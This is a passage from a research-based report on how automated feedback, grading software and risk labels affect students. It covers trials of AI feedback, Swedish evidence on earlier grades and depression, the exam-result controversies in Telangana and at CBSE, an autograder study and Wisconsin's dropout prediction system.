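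The revised essays also scored lower than the first drafts in all three groups, by about 13 points without feedback and about 7 with it, so feedback only limited the decline. Liu and Shi suspect that students were tired, had slightly less time and knew that their course credit did not depend on the result. The study did not report results for weak writers separately, and the average first-draft score of 62 out of 100 suggests that most participants were far from failing.

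Kan and Li (2026), in *The mediating and moderating roles of achievement goal orientation*, found evidence that AI feedback can raise confidence. They followed 148 Chinese students of English for 12 weeks. Two classes received feedback from a GPT-4 system and two from teachers. Writing self-efficacy rose much more with the AI (*d* = 0.94). The benefit was greater for students who wanted to master the subject and smaller for those who mainly wanted to outperform others. But Kan and Li assigned whole classes, without randomisation, so other differences between the classes could have contributed. Students in the AI classes also received comments within about a minute and had to revise and resubmit each essay at least once, and seeing their writing improve every week could have raised their confidence whoever wrote the comments.

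Across the wider literature, the average difference in performance between AI and human feedback is small and uncertain. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* covers 41 studies with 4,813 students. Eleven of the papers compared performance after a task, and the pooled effect was *g* = 0.25 in favour of AI (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). A new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.87 to 1.37. These results cannot establish that AI feedback is as good as a teacher's, because they are compatible with a small disadvantage for AI as well as a sizeable advantage. Students rated AI feedback slightly lower than human feedback (*g* = −0.20), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

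The studies are also a poor match for failing pupils who use current software. Only four of the 41 took place in schools. At least 20 used rule-based systems, such as grammar checkers, and only five used generative AI. The search for studies ended in January 2024, before most current language models existed.

### How many trials measured distress or dropout

None of the seven trials of automated feedback to students in the table below lists anxiety, low mood or stress among its outcomes. One recorded whether students turned up for an exam, but none tracked whether students left their course or school.

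| Trial | Source of the feedback | Outcomes other than performance |
|---|---|---|
| Steinbach and colleagues | Automated system based on AI scoring | Self-concept, intrinsic value |
| Riezebos and colleagues | Automated emails without AI | Missing the final exam |
| Dai and colleagues (two trials) | Generative AI | Autonomy, including self-regulated learning |
| Liebenow and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Accuracy of self-assessment |
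| Liu and Shi | Language model or teacher | Motivation, self-efficacy, relatedness, engagement |
| Ates | Generative AI, fellow students or both | Use of feedback, self-regulated learning |

The largest of these trials, reported in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026), randomly assigned 48 course sections with 1,176 first-year science students to four kinds of feedback on scientific arguments. Students who received AI comments directly improved their drafts more than those who received only peer comments. Those who had to assess their own work before seeing the AI's comments did better on a later task without AI. The trial was long and large enough to record who stopped attending, but its main outcomes were the kind researchers usually look for: the quality of arguments, understanding of the subject and performance on the later task.

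In the meta-analysis of AI and human feedback, two of the 41 studies measured anxiety or apprehension, one measured anger and none measured dropout. In one study, students who received AI feedback were slightly less anxious (an effect of 0.11). The other found a larger difference in apprehension (0.43), but the label is unclear about which group was more apprehensive. Students who received AI feedback did not differ significantly in anger from those who received feedback from teachers or from fellow students. All three studies took place in universities, so they offer little guidance about how a 14-year-old who has just scored zero would react.

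## Earlier school grades and diagnosed depression in Sweden

Linder, Gerdtham and Heckley (2025), in *Adolescent Mental Health*, counted diagnoses of depression and anxiety among Swedish pupils after a reform brought forward their first school grades. Girls who had an extra year of grades received more diagnoses, mainly of depression, while boys showed no clear change. Teachers rather than software gave these grades, but the study is still relevant to automated assessment because it followed whole year groups who received real grades and used medical records instead of a questionnaire. None of the trials of automated feedback counted such diagnoses.

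### The 2012 reform

Until 2012, Swedish pupils received their first grades in year 8, at about 14. That autumn, schools began grading pupils in years 6 and 7 as well. Pupils born in 1998 therefore got their first grades in year 8, those born in 1999 in year 7, and those born in 2000 in year 6, at about 12. The government wanted teachers to spot struggling pupils sooner and parents to know more about their children's progress.

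Pupils received grades at the end of each term, from A to F, with F a fail. Only the final grades, at the end of year 9, counted towards admission to upper secondary school, but many pupils felt that earlier grades mattered a great deal too. Since every pupil had received grades by year 9, the study can estimate only the effect of an extra year of grades, not the effect of having grades rather than none.

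Linder and colleagues looked for diagnoses of internalizing disorders, in which people direct their distress inwards. These disorders included depression, anxiety disorders and severe reactions to stress. The researchers counted only diagnoses made by a hospital or specialist clinic in the calendar year the pupil entered year 9.

### Comparing children born on either side of New Year

Swedish children normally start school in the calendar year they turn seven. A child born on 31 December 1998 and one born the next day are practically the same age, but the second started school a year later. Because of the reform, the second child received grades from year 7 instead of year 8. The government announced the change in 2010, when both were already at school, so their parents could hardly have planned for it.

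A direct comparison of the two would still be misleading. Children born in January are the oldest in their class and those born in December the youngest. When they enter year 9, the January children are almost a year older, and diagnoses become more common with age. Linder and colleagues dealt with this through a method called difference-in-discontinuities, which has three steps:

1. Measure the gap in diagnoses between children born just after and just before 1 January in 1999 and 2000, when the reform separated them.
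2. Measure the same gap around 1 January in 1993, 1994 and 1998, when children on both sides got their first grades in year 8.
3. Subtract the second gap from the first.

Suppose that 1.2 percent of December girls and 1.5 percent of January girls in the earlier cohorts had a diagnosis, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 percent in the reform cohorts. The gap grows from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, so the reform would account for the 0.6-point increase.

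For the actual calculation, Linder and colleagues used all 524,093 children born within six months of these dates. They fitted a line to the monthly rates on each side of New Year to estimate the gap at that point, and corrected for the few children who started school early or late. They left out children born around 1 January in 1995, 1996 and 1997 because other school reforms had begun with those birth years.

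### Which pupils received more diagnoses

An extra year of grades raised the share of girls with a diagnosis by 0.57 percentage points from a base of 1.41 percent, or from about 14 girls in a thousand to 20. The study covered about 46,000 girls around each of the two New Years affected by the reform, which implies roughly 260 additional girls with a diagnosis each time, though the true number could be as low as 40 or close to 500. Depression accounted for most of the rise (0.39 points on a base of 0.73 percent). The estimated rise in anxiety, 0.23 points, was not statistically significant.

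For boys, the estimated rise was 0.06 percentage points on a base of 0.57 percent. The data are also compatible with a rise of 0.4 points, so boys may still have been affected. The difference between the sexes is about 0.5 points with a standard error of about 0.3, so chance could plausibly explain it. Alcohol-related diagnoses seemed to rise among both girls and boys, but those results changed with the statistical model, and Linder and colleagues advise caution about them.

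Most of the effect on girls came from starting grades in year 7 instead of year 8. Diagnoses began to rise before year 9, peaked in that year and fell when the girls entered upper secondary school, although depression rose again a year later. Starting in year 6 instead of year 7 added little. This does not show that grades in year 6 are harmless, because the girls in the comparison group started getting grades just a year later.

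In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Adolescent Mental Health*, Linder, Gerdtham and Heckley (2023) suggest two reasons why year 7 might be worse. Many pupils change school then. Teachers also grade year 7 pupils against the requirements for the end of year 9, with some allowance for age, whereas year 6 has its own requirements. In terms of Kluger and DeNisi's theory, a standard two years away leaves a gap that a pupil cannot close by next term.

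The rise was concentrated among girls whose final grades put them in the second-lowest quarter, where some effects were up to four times the average. Girls in the next quarter up showed a smaller, statistically uncertain rise. Girls in the top and bottom quarters showed no rise, although those in the bottom quarter had presumably received the worst grades. Linder and colleagues suggest that the weakest girls may already have adjusted their expectations. Lowering the standard, one of the four responses to bad news that Kluger and DeNisi describe, may protect a pupil's mood without doing much for her education.

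This breakdown uses final grades, which came after the diagnoses, and depression can lower grades. Some girls in the second-lowest quarter may have been average pupils until they became ill. The result is therefore a poor guide to which 12-year-olds a school should worry about before it gives the first grades.

### How far the result depends on the time trend

The gap between girls born before and after New Year seems to have been growing before the reform. If it would have kept growing without the reform, subtracting the old gap would wrongly attribute part of that growth to the reform. The published study therefore assumes that the gap grew linearly and subtracts the projected gap. The 2023 version did not adjust for this trend.

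| Effect on girls' diagnoses | No trend (2023) | Straight-line trend (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Any internalizing disorder | 0.63 points | 0.57 points |
| Depression | 0.44 points | 0.39 points |
| Anxiety | 0.36 points | 0.23 points |

The first row is not an exact comparison because the 2023 version counted a slightly wider range of disorders. The effect on depression is robust, but the effect on anxiety is statistically significant only without the trend. However, the trend is estimated from three comparison cohorts, which include nobody born between July 1994 and June 1997. If the gap began to grow faster in the last few cohorts, even the published figures would be too high.

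In the other checks, the result for girls changed little when Linder and colleagues narrowed the range of birthdays, replaced the straight line through the monthly rates with a curve, or used only the 1998 cohort for comparison. They also tested for an effect as if the reform had started a year early, with children born in 1998, and found none. These pupils already had the new curriculum that Sweden had introduced in 2011, so the curriculum is an unlikely cause of the result.

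More diagnoses could also mean that more girls saw a doctor. For example, parents might have sought a diagnosis to get extra help at school, but then diagnoses of ADHD and autism should have risen too, and they did not. Poor grades may still have led parents to notice that a daughter was already depressed and to find treatment for her. Some of the additional diagnoses would then be a benefit of grading.

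Swedish surveys suggest that between 9 and 28 percent of adolescent girls often feel depressed or anxious, many times the share with a diagnosis. Linder and colleagues think earlier grades may have affected milder problems too. A 2021 study they cite, by Högberg and colleagues, found more school stress and lower life satisfaction after the Swedish reforms, especially among girls. However, that study relied on pupils' own reports, could not separate the effects of earlier grades from those of the other changes, and gave different results with different comparison groups.

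### Older evidence that grades helped some pupils

Sweden had earlier moved in the opposite direction. From 1969 municipalities could stop giving written grades to pupils aged 10 and 13, and in 1982 a new curriculum abolished them nationwide before year 8. In *Graded Children*, Sjögren (2010) found out from 187 municipalities when each had stopped giving these grades. She then compared about two million people born between 1954 and 1974 by whether their municipality had still graded them.

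In Sjögren's initial estimate, girls without early grades completed about three weeks less schooling. This average effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant once Sjögren allowed for trends that already differed between municipalities. The losses were clearer among children whose parents had only compulsory schooling. Without early grades, daughters in this group were 2 to 6 percentage points less likely to finish upper secondary school, depending on the year group, and sons were 2 to 2.5 points less likely. Sons of university graduates were more likely to take a degree without early grades, and they earned 5 to 9 percent more as adults.

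Politicians had expected the reverse, since one argument for the reform was that grades harmed disadvantaged children. Sjögren suggests that written grades were most useful to parents who found it hard to judge their child's progress from the twice-yearly talks with the teacher, which took place whether or not the school gave grades.

Nguyen, Mergele and Zierow (2020), in *Sweden’s School Reforms to Postpone First Number Grades to Middle School*, review five studies of this reform, three of them led by the education researcher Klapp. Another is by Facchinello, who also describes his findings in *The Impact of Early Grading on Academic Choices*. The studies disagree about who benefited:

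| Researcher | Did better with early grades | Did worse with early grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sjögren | Children of the least educated parents (finishing school) | Sons of university graduates (degrees and earnings) |
| Klapp | Girls (later grades and finishing school) | Pupils of low ability (later grades) |
| Facchinello | Pupils of high ability (school grades) | Pupils of low ability, especially poorer ones (school grades) |

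Linder and colleagues cite Klapp for the finding that pupils without early grades later got lower grades and were less likely to finish school. Nguyen and colleagues report in their review that this was true of girls, but that low-ability pupils got lower grades later if they had been graded early. *The Negative Grading Effect in Sweden’s Criterion-Referenced Grading System* (2021) adds that boys lost more than girls.

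Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher measured. Sjögren grouped people by their parents' education and asked whether they finished school, while Klapp grouped them by ability and looked at their later grades. Early grades can discourage weak pupils and still help them choose a suitable course. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Facchinello found that poorer pupils of low ability lost motivation and got lower grades, but also chose vocational courses that suited them better, and their incomes later improved.

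Klapp also found that academic self-concept and the wish to improve accounted for all of the harm to low-ability pupils' grades. Pupils answered questions such as "Do you think you are good at spelling?" in the spring of year 6, but report cards came at the end of the school year, so the survey may have been too early to show how pupils reacted to those grades.

The older studies do not contradict the result on depression, because grades might make some girls ill and keep others in school, or do both to the same girl. None of these studies measured both diagnoses and school completion in the same pupils, so it is unknown whether early grades do more harm than good overall. The grading systems also differed. In the 1970s teachers used a scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 was the national average, while pupils after 2012 had to meet fixed requirements and could fail.

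### Failing grades and inflated grades

The failing grade was new. Before 2011, pupils in compulsory school could receive one of three passing grades, while the new scale had five passing grades and an F. Collins and Lundstedt studied this change in 2024, and Linder and colleagues report that pupils graded on the new scale were less likely to finish upper secondary school and more likely to have trouble sleeping. Both results would fit the idea that a formal "fail" does particular harm as a risk label. But the new scale also distinguished more finely between passing grades, so some of the harm could have come from pupils seeing that they had only just passed.

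If low grades harm mental health, undeservedly high ones might protect it. In *Grading bias and young adult mental health*, Linder, Nordin and colleagues (2022) studied students who finished upper secondary school between 2001 and 2004. They identified students whose final grades were higher than their result in a standardised test would predict, after allowing for earlier grades and differences between schools. Young women with such grades had better mental health afterwards, but young men did not.

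This fits the 2012 results, but it is weaker evidence because no rule or reform decided who received a generous grade. Teachers see things that a single test misses, such as steady work over a year. A student who is becoming depressed may hand in less work and so get a lower grade than her test result suggests, in which case the illness caused the lower grade.

### Whether pupils lacked help

Linder and colleagues suggest that younger pupils became aware of their weaknesses without getting more help. Some evidence supports the claim that they got no more help. Teachers told the Swedish National Agency for Education that earlier grades made struggling pupils easier to identify, but the agency found no sign that those pupils received more support. The share of pupils with special support fell in the following years, and more than half of schools reported higher costs because of the reform.

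Nobody has tested whether this lack of help caused the depression. Linder and colleagues had no detailed data on individual schools' resources, so they could not check whether girls fared better where schools offered more support. School-wide cuts would also have affected children born on both sides of New Year, so cuts alone cannot easily explain the gap.

The results only partly fit the explanation. The lowest-achieving girls should have had the most bad news and the greatest need for help, yet their diagnoses did not increase. Boys got the same kind of grades from the same schools. The explanation works better if surprise is what matters. Girls at the bottom of the class probably already knew they were doing badly, while those somewhat below the middle may have thought they were doing fine until the first report. Researchers could test this by asking pupils what grades they expect before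 they receive any.

### From teachers' grades to automated scores

These results would apply to software only if the harm came from the score itself, not from the teacher who gave it or from its consequences. A Swedish grade came from someone who knew the pupil. It went to the parents and gave an early indication of the final grades that would decide which courses the pupil could take. Official exam scores from marking software also reach families and may affect a pupil's future. A chatbot's score on a practice essay need not do either, and a pupil who dislikes it can close the chat.

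For automated scores to cause similar harm, pupils would also have to believe them and learn something new from them. The Swedish pupils had never had grades before, but someone who already gets them from a teacher may learn little from an automated score that agrees. However, software can repeat a low score every day, whereas Swedish schools reported grades twice a year. It is uncertain whether harm builds up with repetition. The small additional effect of starting grades in year 6 is no clear evidence that it does, but those pupils received only two extra reports, far fewer than they would with daily scores.

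The evidence covers adolescents up to about age 17, so it does not directly show how a low score from a job coach or an employment office affects adults. Even among 15-year-old girls, there would probably be only one or two depression diagnoses per group in a year in a trial of marking software with 100 girls in each group, far too few to detect an increase like the Swedish one.

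## Exam results software in India, 2019 and 2026

In April 2019 the Indian state of Telangana published school exam results that new software had processed, and some of them were wrong. More than 20 students reportedly died by suicide in the following days. But when subject experts rechecked 53 failed papers by students who had died or attempted suicide, none changed from fail to pass. In 2026 a similar dispute arose over India's national school board, CBSE, whose teachers had marked scanned papers on screen. About 168,000 students asked the board to recheck their papers.

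In both cases teachers read the answers and decided the marks, while software handled the papers or marks up to the published result. Mistakes in that handling could still fail a student who had passed. These students may therefore have been distressed by doubt about whether the result was really theirs, which the Swedish study of early grades did not examine.

### Telangana's results in April 2019

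Telangana's Intermediate exams cover the last two years of school, and the marks count towards places on engineering and medical courses. The Week reported that until 2018 a government body prepared the exam data and a private company processed the results. The exam board then gave both jobs to one firm, Globarena Technologies of Hyderabad, which had won the tender in December 2017. Well before the exams, Globarena failed to process the admission data for several weeks, and the government body had to take it over in August 2018. The firm was also late with a website for paying fees.

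The board announced the results on 18 April 2019. Of about 970,000 students, 328,000 had failed. Some who had sat an exam were listed as absent, and on many mark sheets the separate marks did not add up to the total. One student had passed all his second-year papers, but the website showed a fail in a first-year subject that he remembered passing the year before. Another had earned 99 in a Telugu paper but received zero.

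Challenging a result was difficult. The board's website was down for a couple of days close to the recount deadline, so students could not pay for a recount, according to *How the Telangana Intermediate results fiasco exposed a weakened junior college system*, an opinion article by the academic Padmaja Shaw in The News Minute. Police took away some of the parents and students who gathered outside the board's office. An important entrance exam was due on 3 May, and Shaw writes that half a mark can move an applicant 500 places in the ranking for engineering and medical courses. The state's chief minister stepped in only after about a week, and the government then set up an inquiry.

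By 1 May, 25 students had died by suicide in 11 days, according to NDTV's *Tech Glitch, Wrong Marks Fuelled Telangana Exam Result Chaos* (2019). Some families blamed the government. Relatives of two of the students could not understand how someone with 80 or 90 percent in a subject in class 10 could fail it in class 11. The exam board blamed the students' poor performance. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and neither side had evidence that these deaths did.

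### What the inquiry found

The three-member inquiry concluded that inadequate development and testing of the software had caused errors, but that they were not serious enough to invalidate the results as a whole. The state government passed this finding to the national government, which reported it to parliament in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Suicides Committed by Students* (2019). The inquiry found fault with both the exam board and Globarena, and the two had never signed their contract.

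Some of the errors were human. Examiners recorded marks by filling in bubbles on a sheet for a computer to read. NDTV reported that, in the case of the student with 99, the examiner and two checkers had all missed a wrong entry. The inquiry described this as the only case of its kind and said that bubbling errors had affected very few students. But outsiders could not see how the inquiry had counted the errors, because the government published only a four-page note. An opposition politician said that the full report had 110 pages.

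The inquiry also found no significant difference between the 2019 pass rate and those of the previous two years, so very large-scale errors are unlikely. If the software had wrongly failed 50,000 students, the pass rate would have dropped by about five percentage points. But an error affecting 1,000 students would have lowered it by only a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from the usual variation between years.

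### The 53 rechecked papers

The exam board set up a separate committee to look into the cases of students who had died or attempted suicide. The Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that subject experts rechecked 53 papers these students had failed, and that all 53 remained fails. If the experts were right, faulty software did not cause any of these students to fail a paper they should have passed. This is strong evidence against the belief, common at the time, that it had, and it deserves as much weight as the inquiry's finding that the software was defective.

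The experts who did the recheck worked for a committee of the board whose results were in dispute. The ministry told parliament only whether a paper had changed from fail to pass, so a mark could have risen from 10 to 20 without being reported. The 53 rechecked papers are also weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of others. Even if they had been a random sample of all failed papers, finding no errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to about one in twenty.

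A correct result can also harm a student if the system makes mistakes. Once students knew that some results were wrong, anyone who had failed could reasonably doubt their own. Under Kluger and DeNisi's theory, this doubt might have protected some students by letting them reject the result instead of blaming themselves. For others, it may have prolonged the uncertainty just before an entrance exam. They could not settle the question while the website was down, and poorer families might not have had money at hand for a recount. Some students had already died by the time of the recheck.

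The state later decided to re-mark the failed papers free of charge, but students still had to wait for the results. It again chose Globarena to do the work, with another company overseeing it, which probably did little to reassure families who already distrusted the firm.

It is also unclear how unusual the number of deaths was. Neither the ministry nor NDTV nor The Week gave figures for suicides after the 2017 or 2018 results. If 20 in every 100,000 students of this age died by suicide each year, about six of the 970,000 would die in any 11-day period. Twenty-five is far more than that, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of faulty software from that of exam results in general. Since the pass rate had hardly changed, roughly a third of students presumably failed in 2017 and 2018 as well. Researchers would need to count the deaths in the days after those years' results, using the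 same sources and the same rules for including deaths.

### CBSE's on-screen marking in 2026

The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) announced on 9 February 2026, in a circular to all its schools, that it would introduce on-screen marking for Class 12, the exams at the end of school (CBSE, *Introduction of On-Screen Marking (OSM) for Class XII Examinations*, 2026). The exams began eight days later. Workers scanned each handwritten paper, and a teacher read the scan on a computer and entered the marks. The board hoped for more consistent marking and fewer manual errors.

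CBSE had first tried on-screen marking in 2014, the government's school education secretary said at a press conference covered in Careers360's *CBSE cuts re-evaluation fee to Rs 100; defends OSM*. The scale was far greater in 2026, when teachers marked only about 13,000 of 9.8 million papers by hand. Choudhury reported in *Protect interests of students* that a petition to India's Supreme Court alleged that the teachers had received no formal training. CBSE had told teachers in February to complete practice evaluations.

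CBSE published the results on 13 May. Of 1.77 million candidates, 85.2 percent passed, a lower share than before. Many students complained of unexpectedly low marks in science and mathematics, and some said they had qualified in a competitive entrance exam but failed their school exams, according to The Pioneer's *CBSE Clarifies Class 12 Result 2026 Row, Revaluation Starts May 19* (2026). The education secretary replied that question papers differ every year, which could explain part of the fall.

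More than 400,000 students asked for scans of their papers, NDTV (2026) reported. CBSE later listed the problems that students could report:

- blurred or missing pages
- missing extra sheets, maps or graphs
- another student's paper in place of their own
- marking against the answers to a different version of the exam

One student wrote on social media in May that the physics paper on his account was not his. CBSE officials acknowledged around 20 mismatched papers, according to NDTV's *CBSE Chairman, Secretary Transferred, Panel Formed To Probe Irregularities*. That would be about one in 490,000 papers, but this is probably an underestimate because fewer than a quarter of the candidates had asked for scans, and the others could not have noticed a swap. A student who had received someone else's higher mark also had little reason to report it.

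News On AIR's *Re-evaluation process to begin for CBSE Class 12 examination* (2026) reported that on 28 May India's education minister took responsibility for the discrepancies. In early June the government removed CBSE's chairman and secretary and appointed a one-member committee to investigate how the board had bought the marking service.

### How students could challenge a mark

A CBSE student first had to request a scan, during about a week in May. Anyone who found a problem could then apply between 2 and 7 June for a check of missing or faulty pages, for new marks on particular questions, or for both. CBSE had cut its fees sharply, as set out in CBSE's *Verification of Issues Observed & Re-evaluation* (2026):

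| Step | Old fee (rupees) | Fee in 2026 (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of a paper | 700 | 100 |
| Check for faulty or missing pages | 500 | 100 |
| New marks, per question | 100 | 25 |

The board also promised a refund to students whose marks rose. It still collected 164.7 million rupees, an unaudited figure, according to Hindustan Times' *CBSE collected ₹16.47 crore from students in post-Class 12 result processes* (2026). About 114 million came from scans and 51 million from the checks and new marks. On average, each student who asked for scans paid about 280 rupees for them, and those who went on to challenge a mark paid about 300 more. At the old price, scans of three papers would have cost 2,100 rupees.

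Money was therefore less of an obstacle than it might have been, but for some students the website was a bigger one. Singh (2026) reported in *Coempt Edutek to continue CBSE work* that CBSE's first application site, launched on 19 May, had so many faults that the board shut it down. Students also complained about its replacement. According to NDTV (2026), the board insisted that the second site had worked throughout the June application period.

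Students who have lost confidence may be especially unlikely to complete such a process. They have to suspect a mistake, obtain the paper, find the error and argue for a different mark, all within a few weeks of bad news. Those who believe they deserved the low mark may never start. CBSE also warned that marks could fall as well as rise, so students who had only just passed had more to lose than those who had already failed.

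About 168,000 students applied, nearly one in ten of all candidates. This figure does not measure the error rate, because some students with correct marks will have applied out of disappointment and some with wrong marks will not have applied. CBSE did not say in its guidance how many marks changed. It said only that some change every year and that this does not indicate a problem with the marking. Even a full count of changes would cover only the papers that students chose to challenge, so it would have the same weakness as the Dallas figure.

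Two evaluators checked each paper submitted for re-evaluation. CBSE released 87 percent of the outcomes on 21 June and 99.7 percent by late June, according to Deccan Chronicle's *CBSE Declares 99.7% of Class 12 Re-evaluation Results, Rejects Student's Irregularity Claims* (2026). This was faster than in 2025, when the board began to release outcomes on 27 June and finished on 11 July. Most applicants still waited more than five weeks after the original result for a final mark.

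Some students disputed the new marks. Careers360 reported that CBSE said the student with the wrong physics paper had gained nine marks in the subject after re-evaluation, but he replied that the increase had not come from re-evaluation. According to Kerala Kaumudi, others claimed that their marks had fallen though they had made no request, or that nobody had looked at their papers again. The newspaper also reported that these students had no further stage of review. CBSE offered some students the chance to inspect their original papers at a regional office, and it ran a free 24-hour telephone helpline for stress over exams and results.

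### The Supreme Court

In July the Supreme Court took up a petition seeking binding rules for on-screen marking. The New Indian Express' *SC flags 'creeping problems' in CBSE's OSM amid students' 'frustration'* (2026) quoted the judges as saying, "Look at the amount of frustration of young children." Hindustan Times' *SC asks Centre, CBSE to detail steps taken to fix glitches* (2026) reported that they did not object to digital marking itself but wanted to know how the government would deal with the faults. The judges' remark about frustration reflects their impression of the dispute and does not measure students' distress.

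By August the main concern was university admission. Some students had taken entrance exams for courses that also required a minimum school mark, and their CBSE marks were too low. On 14 August, when some courses had already started, the court asked the board how it could protect these students.

Eleven days later the court refused to reopen the application period. Lawyers for the students had asked for one more week, arguing that website faults had shut some of them out. According to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Refuses To Direct Reopening Of Poral* (2026), the chief justice answered, "If you don't use the bus, you miss the bus." The judges noted that universities had already admitted students on the basis of the results, and they feared thousands of new claims. A legal right to human review helps students much less if the review comes after universities have filled their places.

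### The vendor

CBSE's contractor was Coempt Edu Teck, a Hyderabad firm. Kerala Kaumudi's *Plus-Two on-screen marking* (2026) identifies it as Globarena, the company from the Telangana case, under a new name. The newspaper also reports that CBSE ignored the firm's earlier blacklisting.

None of the four bidders for CBSE's May 2025 tender, including Coempt, met the technical requirements, according to The News Minute. The board changed several requirements before a new tender in August, about six months before the rollout, and Coempt and the much larger Tata Consultancy Services then qualified (Outlook India, *CBSE Relaxed Key Norms Before Rolling Out On-Screen Marking System*, based on the board's internal minutes). A CBSE official said the changes corrected shortcomings in the earlier tenders. Coempt denied that anyone had altered the conditions in its favour.

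The company also denied that its technology was at fault. It blamed the swapped physics paper on manual oversight and said that it had identified the person who did the scanning, according to *Coempt on CBSE-OSM Row* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS. It described its scanners as standard industry models and said that 95 percent of answer sheets were delivered successfully. At 100 rupees each, the fees imply that students requested about 1.1 million scans. If the 95 percent refers to these scans, more than 50,000 would have gone wrong or arrived late.

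Coempt may be right that a person made the mistake, but the student still received the wrong mark, just as the Telangana student who scored 99 received zero because someone filled in a bubble wrongly. A test of the software alone would have missed both errors. To protect students, an exam board has to test the whole process with real papers, including the people who scan them and enter the marks.

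The company kept its role in the re-evaluation, though CBSE moved the data to its own servers. In June, CBSE officials said they would penalise Coempt. By October they had not settled its payment or a fine, according to Hindustan Times' *Payment, fine for CBSE vendor still up in the air* (2026). When asked whether the board had imposed any penalties, CBSE's finance department replied that it had no such information.

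### Wrong marks from a short-answer autograder

Neither Indian case shows how a mistaken mark affects a student, because nobody compared students given mistaken marks with similar students given correct ones. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison at a large public university in the United States. Students on an introductory programming course read short pieces of Python code and described in plain English what the code did. An AI autograder marked each description right or wrong, then showed model answers and a labelled diagram. The students then worked on slightly altered versions of the same problems, so the researchers could see how a mistaken mark in the first round affected performance in the second.

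The researchers could not assign mistakes at random, since that would have meant forcing some students to write wrong answers. Instead they adjusted for differences among students and among questions, question order, and students' confidence in their answers. Some other difference could still explain part of the results.

Students learned less when the autograder marked a wrong answer as right. Many skimmed or skipped the explanation, and those who read it seemed reluctant to accept that their answer was wrong after it had been marked right. Strong students noticed these grading errors less often than weak students, and the strong students' later performance fell further. An appeals process is unlikely to correct such errors, because students who are happy with a mark seldom ask for a review.

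The opposite mistake, marking a right answer wrong, had a less consistent effect. It lowered later performance among students who did the problems in a survey, but not among those who did them in an interview. When performance fell, students had often reworded a good answer until it was too vague to count as correct. The interviewers had asked students to explain their thinking after each mark, and Li and colleagues suggest that this extra thought protected them. Students who use a marking program alone are closer to the survey group, because they have no interviewer asking them to explain their thinking.

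Earlier studies that they cite found that students often appealed against an autograder when their answers were wrong, and overestimated how often such software marks right answers wrong. Some of the Indian students who distrusted their results may have made the same mistake. But the programming students could check their marks against model answers at once, while CBSE students had to pay for a scan before they could start checking.

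The American study measured how long students spent on feedback, whether they could tell if their answers were right, and how well they did afterwards. It did not measure distress, and a wrong mark on a practice problem has none of the consequences of a failed school exam.

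## Dropout prediction and risk labels in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted which pupils in the middle grades would fail to graduate from high school on time. It takes years to find out whether such a prediction was right, so nobody could check it as the Indian students could check their marks, by asking for a scan of their paper. Roughly seven in ten pupils labelled "high risk" graduated on time. The labels went to school staff, so they could harm pupils mainly by changing how adults treated them. Evidence on labels that young people do see comes from other states.

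### What school staff saw

Twice a year, schools received a list of their pupils with each name marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (Townsend, 2023) describes these lists. Townsend wrote the article with Maurice Newton when both were in their last year at a Wisconsin high school.

Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction rated attendance as high risk if a pupil had missed more than 20 days in the previous year, and behaviour as high risk after three or more days of suspension. A counsellor could help with these problems, but the overall score used more than 40 pieces of information, including race and family income, which schools cannot change.

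Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, report that the main users were high school counsellors, who used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. Each year about 11 percent of pupils received the high-risk label and 6 percent the moderate one. Around two-thirds of school districts logged in at least once a year.

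The department published a guide, offered training and recommended that schools start with the high-risk group, but it let schools decide what help to give. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what schools did for the pupils.

### How many labels were false alarms

Perdomo and colleagues compared the risk labels of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 percent of high-risk pupils. The system ranked pupils fairly well, giving a randomly chosen graduate a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80 percent of the time.

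The score was a much worse estimate of pupils' chances of graduating on time. About 80 percent of White pupils with a score of about 35 graduated on time, as did about 80 percent of other pupils with a score of about 60. A counsellor who took the state's explanation of the score literally would have been far too pessimistic about both groups.

Even a fairly accurate system produces many false alarms when most pupils succeed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pupils will drop out, and that the software flags 60 percent of them. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 900 who will graduate, which adds 90 false alarms to the 60 correct warnings. Six in ten flagged pupils would have graduated. The other rows of the table show what two kinds of improvement would achieve:

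| Future dropouts flagged | Future graduates flagged | All flagged pupils | Flagged pupils who would graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 150 | 90 (60%) |
| 90% | 10% | 180 | 90 (50%) |
| 60% | 5% | 105 | 45 (43%) |

Even if software finds almost every future dropout, half of its warnings are still wrong. Halving the number of graduates it wrongly flags reduces the share of false alarms more, because graduates outnumber dropouts nine to one. In a school where 30 percent of pupils drop out, only 28 percent of the warnings from the software in the first row would be false alarms.

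Wisconsin's own figures imply that about 110 of every 1,000 pupils were labeled high risk, and that up to 77 of them graduated on time. About 35 of the 1,000 were labeled low or moderate risk but did not graduate on time, so the high-risk label missed roughly half of the pupils who needed help.

### False alarms by race

In April 2023 the news organisation The Markup published an investigation of the system by the reporter Todd Feathers. According to Townsend's summary, it found that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. The first figure can only refer to students whom the system predicted would not graduate on time, since its low-risk predictions were nearly always right. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar error rate for that group.

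The second finding seems to conflict with theirs. They found that the scores understated White pupils' chances by more, so at any given score a White pupil was more likely to be a false alarm. Both findings can be true, because there are two ways to count false alarms. One can ask what share of labelled pupils graduated, or what share of graduates had carried the label. In 2019–20 about 75 percent of Black students and 94 percent of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time. The numbers of labels in this example are invented:

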